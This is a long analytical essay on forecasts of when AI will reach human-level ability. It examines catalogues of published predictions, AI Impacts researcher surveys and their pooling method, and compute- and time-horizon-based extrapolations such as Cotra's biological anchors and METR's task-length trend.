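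The label apparently covered experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition, as well as non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. An AI researcher who offered an argument would therefore count as a non-expert, as happened to Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of general AI. Brad Darrach, the journalist behind the disputed Minsky quotation, counted as an expert. Five people, including Good and Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Grace noticed only about ten obviously misplaced entries in a quick look through the 95, so the label was related to expertise, but too weakly for the result to mean much.

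Armstrong responded with a new breakdown by occupation, which Grace published. The table below compares it with the median dates from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*. "AGI researchers" are those who work specifically on general intelligence.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
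| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups since 2000 are tiny, with 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, six futurists and six others. But their predictions differ, and the people furthest from the field gave much later dates than the other groups. AI Impacts suggests that the AGI researchers may have expected human-level AI sooner because they knew more about it, or may equally have chosen their jobs because they already expected it soon. We can't tell from the catalogue which explanation is right.

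### Whose predictions were they?

AI Impacts also cleaned up the collection by removing duplicates, surveys that had counted as a single prediction, and repeat predictions by one person within ten years. It then added a few missing predictions, which left 65. For each statement, it recorded up to two dates instead of one median: the earliest year by which the statement implied that AI was more likely than not, and the latest year at which the statement implied that AI was still unlikely. The medians were 2037 and 2033, against 2030 for Armstrong's method, so the method made little difference to the typical date. At least half of the predicted arrival dates were still in the future in December 2026, so nobody can yet judge whether they were right.

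Cleaning could not make the sample representative. Muehlhauser, in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, found that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from three sources. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who had met on internet mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI had created, and one of MIRI's founders belonged to the futurist group, so many of the predictions came from sources connected to the searchers. Muehlhauser suspected that people with contacts in machine learning might have found quite different predictions, and he had come across several himself that were not in the collection.

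Predictions of early dates are also more likely to be published. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* notes that people tend to state beliefs they think others do not share, and estimates that the bias makes the median predicted date less than a decade earlier.

Muehlhauser drew no strong conclusions from patterns in the data, which seems right. He also disagreed with the popular story that AI researchers have repeatedly promised human-level machines, since few did so after about 1973. The catalogue fits his account, as it has only three individual predictions made between 1971 and 1992.

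### Has the date always been twenty years away?

That gap makes it hard to show from these predictions that AI has "always" been twenty years away. Most of them were made within about twenty years of one another, and the 23 from Kruel's interviews were made within two, so they provide very little evidence about change over half a century.

The oldest predictions do look different from later ones. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that all six predictions from before 1980 gave a shorter time to AI than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance of all six doing so would be (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. Armstrong also found no predictions from before the 1990s that gave a date more than fifty years ahead, partly because early sceptics tended to call AI impossible, which gave him no date to record.

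Predictions from before and after 2000 are more alike. The share of people who expected AI within any given number of years differed by at most about 15 percentage points between the two periods. But with only about 18 usable dates from before 2000 and 41 from after, the difference would have to reach nearly 40 points to be significant at the usual 5% level on a standard test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov). Expectations could therefore have changed considerably without the change being detectable in this sample.

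The comparison with failed predictions has a different flaw. AI Impacts explains it with a simple hypothetical case, and a similar one can be worked through in full. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predict AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all three of the ten-year predictions have failed, along with two of the twenty-year predictions and one of the thirty-year predictions. Half of the failures are ten-year predictions, although only a third of all the predictions were. If people's habits never change, then, failed predictions should look shorter than the full set. If the two look the same, recent predictions must have been shorter than the old ones, which is a change and not a repetition. (With 15 failures to go on, it would be unwise to insist on this either.)

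### Would an honest forecaster keep moving the date?

AI Impacts notes that even if the predicted distance had stayed at twenty years for decades, the predictions could still have contained information, because some reasonable beliefs about the date look the same after time has passed.

A hypothetical forecaster, Edith, begins in 1960 and believes that parity has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any year if it has not arrived already. The chance of twenty years without it is 0.966²⁰, almost exactly half, so her even-odds date is 1980. In 1980 there is still no parity, and she has learned nothing that changes the yearly figure, so her new date is 2000. In 2000 she moves it to 2020, which also passes without parity. If 3.4% was correct, all three forecasts were perfectly calibrated, although a critic would say she had been wrong three times running. The chance of three such misses was one in eight.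 Her forecast was also of some use for planning, since it implied a 16% chance of parity within any five years.

Edith is oddly certain about the yearly chance, and Frank is less sure. In 1960 he gives a 50% probability that parity is easy, with an even chance of arriving in any ten years, and 50% that it is hard, with an even chance in any forty. The probability of twenty years without parity is 0.25 if it is easy and 0.71 if it is hard. By 1980 Frank should therefore have lowered his probability that it is easy to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.71), or 26%. By 2000 it should be 11%.

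| Year of forecast | Edith's even-odds date | Frank's even-odds date |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1980 (20 years ahead) | 1979 (19 years) |
| 1980 | 2000 (20 years) | 2007 (27 years) |
| 2000 | 2020 (20 years) | 2034 (34 years) |

Frank's predicted date recedes by more than a year each year, because every year without parity is some evidence that parity is hard to reach. Someone like Frank could have kept predicting parity in twenty years only if encouraging progress in AI had offset that evidence. A forecaster who always says twenty years may therefore be paying close attention to the field, but could equally be repeating whatever number sounds respectable, and we can't tell which from the constant distance alone.

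A better test is whether the distance changes when important evidence arrives. Since 2012 it has changed a great deal. Grace and colleagues found that researchers' even-odds date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes estimates generally falling among several kinds of forecaster. One of the best-documented individual cases is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his median date was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by that November and 2027 by December 2022. The two earliest figures are rough conversions from the probabilities he had given for 2040. Even allowing for that, the distance fell from about fifty years to five in under five years. It may have fallen too far, but the change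 is hard to explain as a habit of always saying twenty years.

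## Surveys of AI researchers from 1972 to 2024

Surveys can reach researchers who have never written about parity, whom catalogues of published predictions leave out. They can also put the same question to everyone, although many will not reply. In surveys since 2012, the estimated date for a 50% chance of parity has ranged from 2040 to 2164, and much of that spread comes from how the questions were worded.

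### From Michie's poll to the AI Impacts series

Donald Michie, a British AI researcher who had worked with Turing during the war, ran the earliest known poll in 1972. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level. Only 27% expected this within twenty years. The other 73% were right that it would not happen by 1992, which is a much better record than the founders had. But their forecast was easy to get right, since it covered both people who expected parity in fifty years and people who expected it in three hundred.

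Forty years later, in 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 549 people to estimate the probability that a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Of the 170 who replied, the median respondent gave this a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075.

Müller and Bostrom had invited the 170 respondents from conferences on the philosophy of AI and on general AI, the Greek AI society, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. About 65% of the general AI group replied, compared with 29% of the most-cited authors and 10% of the Greek society, so the general AI group supplied 42% of the answers although it was only a fifth of the people invited. Its median date was 2040, compared with 2050 for the most-cited authors. In the catalogue of published predictions, researchers who specialise in general intelligence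 also expected it sooner than their colleagues did.

The surveys that Katja Grace has led at AI Impacts since 2016 invite researchers who have recently published at leading venues, so the choice of whom to invite does not depend on the surveyors' opinion of who is an expert. The 2016 and 2022 surveys used two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and from 2023 the series used six venues. The table gives the pooled date for a 50% chance of each milestone.

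| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

HLMI is a harder test than Müller and Bostrom's, because machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This may be why the 2016 survey's date was 21 years later than theirs. The 2022 figure sometimes appears as 2060, because Grace and colleagues later made small changes to their code and data cleaning.

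Portfolio reports that in the latest round the surveyors sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses. They then removed responses from people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. They did not publish the results until September 2026.

Other surveys from the same period gave dates similar to 2061 and 2059. Rose Hadshar, who compiled estimates with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists 2068 for a survey that Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran in 2018, and 2060 for one that Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019. Zhang's team surveyed 524 authors from the same two conferences. AI Impacts warns that Zhang's team reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, so much of the data is not directly comparable.

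### Calculating the pooled year

No respondent in the AI Impacts surveys gives the published year, which comes out of a calculation with three steps.

First, each respondent's answers give three pairs of a year and a probability. Half the respondents say how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

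Second, the surveyors fit a smooth curve to each person's three points. They use gamma distributions, whose curves start at zero on the day of the survey and climb towards 100%. One number sets the curve's shape and another sets how far it stretches over time. The surveyors choose the two numbers that minimize the total of the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities.

Third, they average the heights of all the curves at each year. If Fᵢ(t) is respondent i's probability of HLMI within t years, the pooled probability is

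F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

and the published date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

Take two invented respondents who answer in December 2024. Gita says that the chance will reach 10% in 3 years, 50% in 10 and 90% in 23. Hugo, who got the other form of the question, gives a 3% chance within 10 years, 11% within 20 and 30% within 40. Both sets of answers lie very close to a gamma curve with the formula

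F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/s) × e^(−t/s)

where s is about 6 years for Gita and 36 for Hugo. Hugo's curve reaches 50% after about 60 years, in 2084. He never named that year, and his last answer was about 2064, so his even-odds date depends on the shape of the curve as well as on what he said.

| Year | Gita | Hugo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2034 | 50% | 3% | 26% |
| 2046 | 88% | 13% | 50% |
| 2064 | 99% | 30% | 65% |
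| 2084 | nearly 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 2124 | nearly 100% | 77% | 88% |

The pooled forecast reaches 50% in 2046, thirteen years before the midpoint of Gita's and Hugo's own even-odds dates. Gita is nearly sure HLMI will arrive by 2046 and Hugo thinks it improbable, so the pooled 50% mostly reflects their disagreement.

A third respondent, Irma, answers "never". The surveyors enter this as 100 million years, which keeps Irma's curve at zero for every date that matters. The average of the three curves reaches 50% when Gita's and Hugo's probabilities add up to 150%, which happens in 2084, 38 years later than without Irma. In a sample of thousands, no single person has this much influence, but a sizeable minority of firm sceptics does.

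*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers to see how much these choices matter. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it often cannot pass through all three of a respondent's answers. In one bad case, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Even so, replacing the gamma curves with more flexible curves that match every answer barely changed the pooled result.

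The choice of average matters more. In the early years, a few people who give high probabilities lift the mean above the median, and later a few who give low probabilities hold it down. For FAOL, the 2023 pooled curve reaches 80% only in 2843. Adamczewski prefers the median, which gives a more confident forecast, but has very low confidence that it improves on the mean.

Published graphs can also hide how much respondents disagree, because the narrow band around the pooled curve shows only the uncertainty from surveying a sample of researchers. The band was thinner in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was larger, and Grace and colleagues point out that opinions had not converged. Among 2023 respondents who gave the year by which they thought HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years ahead.

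### Asking for a year or for a probability

The two forms of the question get inconsistent answers, even though the surveyors assign them at random and the people who get each form should hold much the same views on average. In the raw 2023 answers that Adamczewski tabulates, the median person asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50% said in 20 years, while the median person asked for the chance within 20 years said 30%.

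The discrepancy is easiest to see in the answers about retail salespeople. When AI Impacts asked for the year in which the chance of automating the job would reach 50%, only about 15% of respondents named a year later than 2043. When it asked other respondents for the chance by 2043, half said 50% or less. These two shares should be nearly equal, because anyone who gives less than a 50% chance by 2043 must expect the chance to reach 50% after 2043.

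In all three surveys up to 2023, respondents gave later dates when asked for the probability of an event by given years than when asked for the year it would reach a given probability. They may take the years in the question as a hint about the right time scale, though nobody has shown that this is the cause. The form of the question changed the 2023 date for HLMI by 17 years, more than the 13-year shift in opinion between 2022 and 2023. Averaging the answers to the two forms keeps successive surveys comparable, but the average could still be wrong, since the true date could lie near either answer or outside both.

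### Every task or every occupation

The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and FAOL is even larger. FAOL should logically come no later than HLMI, yet its forecast date was 75 years later in the 2016 survey, about 104 years later in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL also appears in the raw answers, so the pooling method did not create it. In 2023, respondents asked when the probability would reach 50% gave a median of 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. Those asked for the probability within 20 years gave a median of 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

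Grace and colleagues write that the gap would seem to be a framing effect if the two questions describe the same event, but respondents may see the questions as less closely connected than they look. Besides the possible misreadings about physical work and adoption, the surveyors mention two differences in how they asked the questions.

Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so some people answering about FAOL may have allowed for a war or some other catastrophe. This could explain part of the gap, but explaining all of it would require respondents to have thought such a catastrophe implausibly likely. The pooled HLMI curve reaches 80% in about 2110, when the FAOL curve is at roughly 50%. To lower the HLMI figure that far, respondents would on average have to put the chance of a permanent end to progress at nearly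 40%.

The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, so they had a hard case in mind when they chose a year. Respondents who got the HLMI question had no such prompt and may have pictured a generally very clever machine without going through the tasks it would have to do.

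Another oddity in the 2023 answers supports this explanation. Respondents put even odds on HLMI in 24 years, but on AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27. Mathematicians do solve such problems now and then, so a machine better than people at every task should be able to as well. It seems that people who answered about HLMI were not checking their date against the hardest tasks. (An AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, so in this case the hard task was much nearer than they thought.)

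Respondents mostly named jobs rather like their own as the last to be automated, which also counts against the idea that "occupation" made them think of physical work. According to the preprint by Grace and colleagues, the most common category in 2023 was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by life, physical and social science with 77, then healthcare practitioners, management and the arts. Some medical work is physical, but if respondents had been thinking mainly of robots, we would expect plumbers and roofers near the top of the list.

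The gap implies that many respondents have no settled date in mind and work out an answer on the spot, which depends on what the question has just made them think of. Nobody can say which date is closer to their considered opinion, though a little evidence favors the HLMI date. Grace and colleagues also asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they entered it. An area that had covered a fifth of the distance in five years would need another twenty at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This is only weak support for the HLMI date, because the method assumes a constant pace and progress in one area is easier than progress in all of them.

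Readers rarely hear about the later date. Adamczewski looked at twenty articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either figure. Six gave only HLMI, one gave both, and none gave only FAOL. To keep people from picking the number they prefer, Adamczewski combines the two sets of answers and gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Combining them is reasonable if both questions distort people's answers about equally. But if the list of occupations misled respondents, or the HLMI question made them careless, the less reliable answers will distort the combined estimate. It seems safer to report both dates and say that they conflict.

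Another problem with FAOL is that opinion about it is polarised. Many of the individual curves from 2023 are close to zero in 2100, and many others are close to 100%. Like the date for Gita and Hugo, the pooled year of 2116 averages two camps, and few respondents would give it as their own view.

### Who answers and who does not

Between 79% and 90% of the people invited to each round did not take part. Their absence could skew the results considerably if their views differed from those of the participants.

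The surveyors have tried to limit the problem. Their 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. They first offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another, found that payment clearly raised the response rate, and then offered $50 to everyone for about 15 minutes' work. Of the people who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% finished the survey, so few can have quit because the questions annoyed them.

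AI Impacts also compared respondents with non-respondents and found that women took part at 66% of the average rate and people who had taken their first degree in Asia at 84%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also reports that authors with more than 1,000 citations took part at 69% of the average rate. The lower rate among people educated in Asia makes the pooled forecast slightly later, because this group expected HLMI 11 years earlier than people educated elsewhere. Even if half of all the researchers invited had studied in Asia, correcting for their lower participation would make the pooled year only about one year earlier.

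Bias from opinion is harder to measure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. The invitation revealed that the survey was about the future of AI, so researchers who think long-range forecasting is a waste of time had a reason to ignore it. In 2024 the surveyors provided a link where people who declined could explain why. Only twelve used it, and two of them said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research.

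In 2023 only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people, which is good evidence that enthusiasts don't dominate the sample. But it also means that most of the experts were estimating something they had not thought about very much. This may help explain why the wording of the questions affects their answers so strongly.

According to Portfolio, the surveyors believe that the 2024 round probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies have been publishing less and less at the six venues. A researcher whose company keeps its results secret may never be invited. Researchers at these companies see unreleased models before anyone else, so the survey misses some of the best-informed opinion.

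Including them would probably make the date earlier, since leaders of the main AI companies expect much faster progress than the median expert. The change might be small, because all responses count equally and a few hundred extra people among thousands cannot move an average very far. Their knowledge would make it reasonable to give them more weight, but they also have careers, and often shares, that depend on the technology arriving soon.

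### The age of the latest answers

The 2042 date comes from answers that researchers gave in December 2024. AI Impacts published them 21 months later, and they are now two years old. Their age matters because the date had moved by five years in the 14 months before the survey and by about thirteen in the 14 months before that.

The trend rests on a single interval, and newer surveys do not clearly support extending it. If the date had kept moving five years earlier every 14 months, it would have gone from 2042 to about 2033 by December 2026. In spring 2026, however, the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a headline date of 2050 for AGI, on a definition that leaves out physical work.

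An October 2026 Cybernews poll points the other way. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, describes an online survey of 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI. The survey defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. Of the respondents, 22% said AGI already exists, another 24% expected it within two years, and 19% in three to five. The median answer therefore falls between late 2029 and late 2031.

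The sample is small, and the definition is far easier to meet than HLMI's because it omits cost and physical work and requires a wide range of tasks rather than every task. Respondents also disagreed about what is still missing, with 52% saying that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. The poll suggests that opinion has kept changing since 2024, but it cannot provide an updated figure for HLMI, and there will not be one until AI Impacts publishes another round.

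### What the moving date shows about accuracy

Between 2016 and 2024 the even-odds date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier, and the time remaining fell from 45 years to 18. Most of this was a real change of opinion. The questions were almost identical each time, so framing effects should be similar in every round. The sample grew from two venues to six in 2023, but respondents from the original two had very similar views to the rest. The fall from 2022 to 2023 was also very unlikely to be due to chance, with a p-value of 0.0001 among people who named years.

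Between those two surveys, respondents seem to have shortened their estimates of the time remaining by about a third, whichever question they got. The date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier and the date for HLMI only 13, but HLMI went from 38 years away to 24, a drop of 37%, and FAOL from 142 to 93, a drop of 35%. Near-term forecasts changed much less in absolute terms. The dates for the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys moved earlier by an average of one year.

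If nobody in 2022 could have known how good the next year's language models would be, 2060 could have been a reasonable forecast that year and 2047 a better-informed one in 2023. Alternatively, researchers may have overreacted to a year of striking products and headlines. The surveys cannot show which explanation is right, because they record what people believed and not whether the evidence justified it.

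The direction of the changes is slightly more informative. Forecasters who take all the evidence into account should not be able to predict which way their next revision will go, because if they could, they should make it now. The forecast date for HLMI has moved earlier all three times. That may mean researchers have been too slow to accept how fast the field is moving. But three changes in random directions would all go the same way a quarter of the time, and the first change was only a year or two, so the evidence is weak.

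Between the 2016 survey and the later ones, the forecast date for machines doing every task moved earlier, but the dates for 15 of the 18 individual tasks that Grace and colleagues compare moved later. Part of this can be explained by the passage of time. People who expect a task within five years have to name a later date if six pass without it, whereas those who expect a milestone in 45 years do not. Still, researchers who had been too optimistic about many individual tasks were becoming more optimistic about when machines would do all of them, which is a reason not to assume that their forecasts were steadily becoming more accurate.

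Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted progress during 2025 about equally well. Those who expected HLMI later did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who agree about next year's models can disagree by decades about HLMI, because they differ over what those models will lead to. A good short-range record may therefore be little help in deciding whose long-range date to believe.

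The pooled forecasts have not yet been properly tested. The pooled forecast in the 2023 survey was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. If HLMI has not arrived by the end of 2027, that forecast will have a Brier score of 0.01, as would the same forecast from someone who expected HLMI in 2030 or in 2300.

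## Forecasts computed from trends in computing and performance

Researchers' answers change with the wording of the question, so some forecasters calculate a date instead. They choose a quantity that has grown steadily, measure how fast it doubles, and decide what level would match human ability. If the doubling time stays constant, then

years to go = doubling time × log₂(required level / present level)

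The logarithm counts the doublings still to come. Growing a thousandfold, for example, takes about ten.

Anyone can check the doubling time and the present level against measurements, but not the required level, because no machine has reached it. Most arguments about these forecasts end up being about the required level.

### Matching the speed of the brain

In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina to estimate the computing power needed to match the brain. He estimated that the retina detects edges or motion at a million points about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed around 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second (1,000,000 × 10 × 100). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave him 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole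 brain. He extended the trend in computer prices and expected cheap machines of that speed in the 2020s.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil instead estimated the brain's speed from its connections. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In 1997, $2,000 worth of neural-network chips could do about 2 billion such calculations a second, and he expected that figure to double every year. The brain was ten million times faster, a gap of about 23 doublings, so $2,000 worth of chips would match it in 2020. Moravec's figure for the brain is 200 times lower, but using it in Kurzweil's calculation moves the date only about eight years earlier.

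Moravec's hardware forecast was good. By 2022 a graphics card costing about $1,600 could do nearly 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second. Kurzweil's hardware forecast was too optimistic, since nothing at that price came close to 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in 2020. But neither calculation gives a date for parity, because a computer as fast as a brain still needs a program. Kurzweil's 2029 date for parity allows nine years after the hardware was due for the software to catch up, but he had no trend to base that interval on.

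### Biological anchors

Modern AI developers create most of that program by training a neural network, and a forecaster can try to estimate the cost of the training. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy, estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020, and when somebody could afford it. Transformative AI here means software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

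The first input is the computation needed, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Cotra assumed that the brain does roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, so a person who learns for a billion seconds, about 32 years, uses 10²⁴ FLOP. All the nervous systems in the history of evolution might have used 10⁴¹ FLOP. Most of Cotra's estimates lie between these two figures and start from a neural network that does about as much computation as a brain. For these estimates, Cotra multiplied the number of examples the network would need by the time it has to act before it learns whether it did well, which could be seconds for predicting a word but months for running a business.

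Cotra gave 5% of the weight to the lifetime estimate, 10% to the evolution estimate and 65% to three versions of the neural-network estimate, with short, medium and long waits for feedback. She gave another 10% to a version that based the size of the network's description on the human genome, and the last 10% to the possibility that all of these estimates were too low.

The other inputs determine when that much computation becomes affordable. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the computation a dollar buys would double every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

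In a simplified version of the model, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. By 2025 it should buy four times as much, and better algorithms should make each operation go about four times as far. A billion dollars would then buy the equivalent of 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP run with 2020 algorithms. After that, falling prices add 0.4 doublings a year, better algorithms 0.4 and rising spending 0.5, so the effective compute a developer can afford grows tenfold every 2.6 years. Spending reaches its ceiling in about 2042, after which each tenfold gain takes about four years.

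| Training computation needed (FLOP) | Year it becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Before 2025 |
| 10³⁰ | 2032 |
| 10³³ | 2040 |
| 10³⁶ | 2050 |
| 10⁴¹ | 2070 |

The computing requirement affects the forecast date most. If the requirement is 10³³ FLOP, halving the rate of progress in prices, algorithms or spending delays the date by about three years, from 2040 to 2043. Making the requirement a thousand times larger delays it by ten years, and a factor of a thousand is small compared with the gap between 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹ FLOP.

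Errors in several trends can together still change the forecast. Cotra's full model gave an 8% chance that the computation would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Hadshar reports that these chances fell to about 3%, 20% and 61% when the Forecasting Research Institute replaced some of the inputs with superforecasters' predictions and left the training requirement unchanged.

All these figures are chances that someone could afford the training, which differ from the chances that the AI would exist. Cotra thought the model would overstate the chance of transformative AI in the next few years, when data or testing might also hold developers back. She thought it would probably understate the chance over fifty years, since someone might have found another route by then. For the years in between, she was unsure which error was larger and used the output as a rough guide.

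In 2022 Cotra's own median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to 2040. One reason was that Cotra now thought an AI that could automate AI research might be enough, because it could bring about the rest of the transformation. Another was that training with quick feedback now seemed more likely to work. Both reasons lowered the estimate of the computation required, which nobody can measure, and much of the ten-year change came from that estimate.

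### METR's time horizon

Training computation is an input to a model and does not show what the model can do. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's performance by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors with an average of about five years' experience attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

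A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. Models usually finish much faster than people when they succeed. The chance of success also isn't 50% on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

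*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and stood at around 110 minutes for the best models. A working month is about 167 hours, or 91 times as long. Reaching it would take 6.5 doublings, or just under four years at that rate. The paper predicted that, if the results carried over to real work, AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years.

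The doubling time depends on where the trend starts. METR (2026) put it at 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Trends with later starting points fit recent models better but are based on fewer models. The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, the estimate for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed.

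The present level is also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could not tell where its limit was. People had been timed on only five of the 31 tasks that METR rated at eight hours or more. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

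An employer would want a worker who succeeds more than half the time, so some forecasters use the 80% horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculates that what models can do half the time now, they will be able to do 80% of the time two doublings later. Opus 4.6 would then have an 80% horizon of about three hours. Starting from there, the formula gives these waiting times from February 2026, in years:

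| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 196 days | Every 131 days | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| One working year | 5.0 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Three working years | 5.9 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| A hundred working years | 8.6 | 5.7 | 3.9 |

### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, built its model on this trend. The first milestone the model forecasts is an automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model uses the time horizon to estimate how much effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms) an automated coder would need, then simulates how quickly effective compute will grow. Unlike the simple formula, it allows for AI speeding up AI research, so later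 doublings can be faster.

The group has moved its dates both later and earlier. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI automates coding in 2027. The group pushed its forecasts back in December 2025, and The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* quoted Kokotajlo as expecting "around 2030". In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

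They had switched to METR's enlarged set of tasks and added three new models, whose time horizons fit the fast trend since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

With a three-hour starting point, the simple formula gives a wait of 60 months using the old inputs and 38 using the new ones. Roughly 16 months of that reduction come from the shorter doubling time, which was based on measurements, and roughly 6 from the lower threshold, which was based on one person's reaction to one model.

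### Choosing the threshold

Because the forecast depends on the logarithm of the threshold, a tenfold error in the threshold changes it by only 3.3 doublings. But nobody knows whether the error is that small. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. If models keep failing at some part of the job however short the task is, lengthening their time horizon will not produce an automated coder.

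METR itself gives reasons to doubt that a model's time horizon shows whether it can do a job. Its contractors start each task knowing nothing about the project, so an eight-hour task is a day's work for a new hire and perhaps much less for someone who knows the code. The tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and results that a computer can mark, and models did worse on messier ones. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are contrived and the people METR timed are a small, biased sample. That seems too strong, since successive models improve so regularly on the benchmark that it probably measures some real ability. But Witkin is right that we cannot tell from it how much of that ability a job needs.

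The modellers replied in August 2026 by adding two other ways of setting the threshold. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

time to go = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

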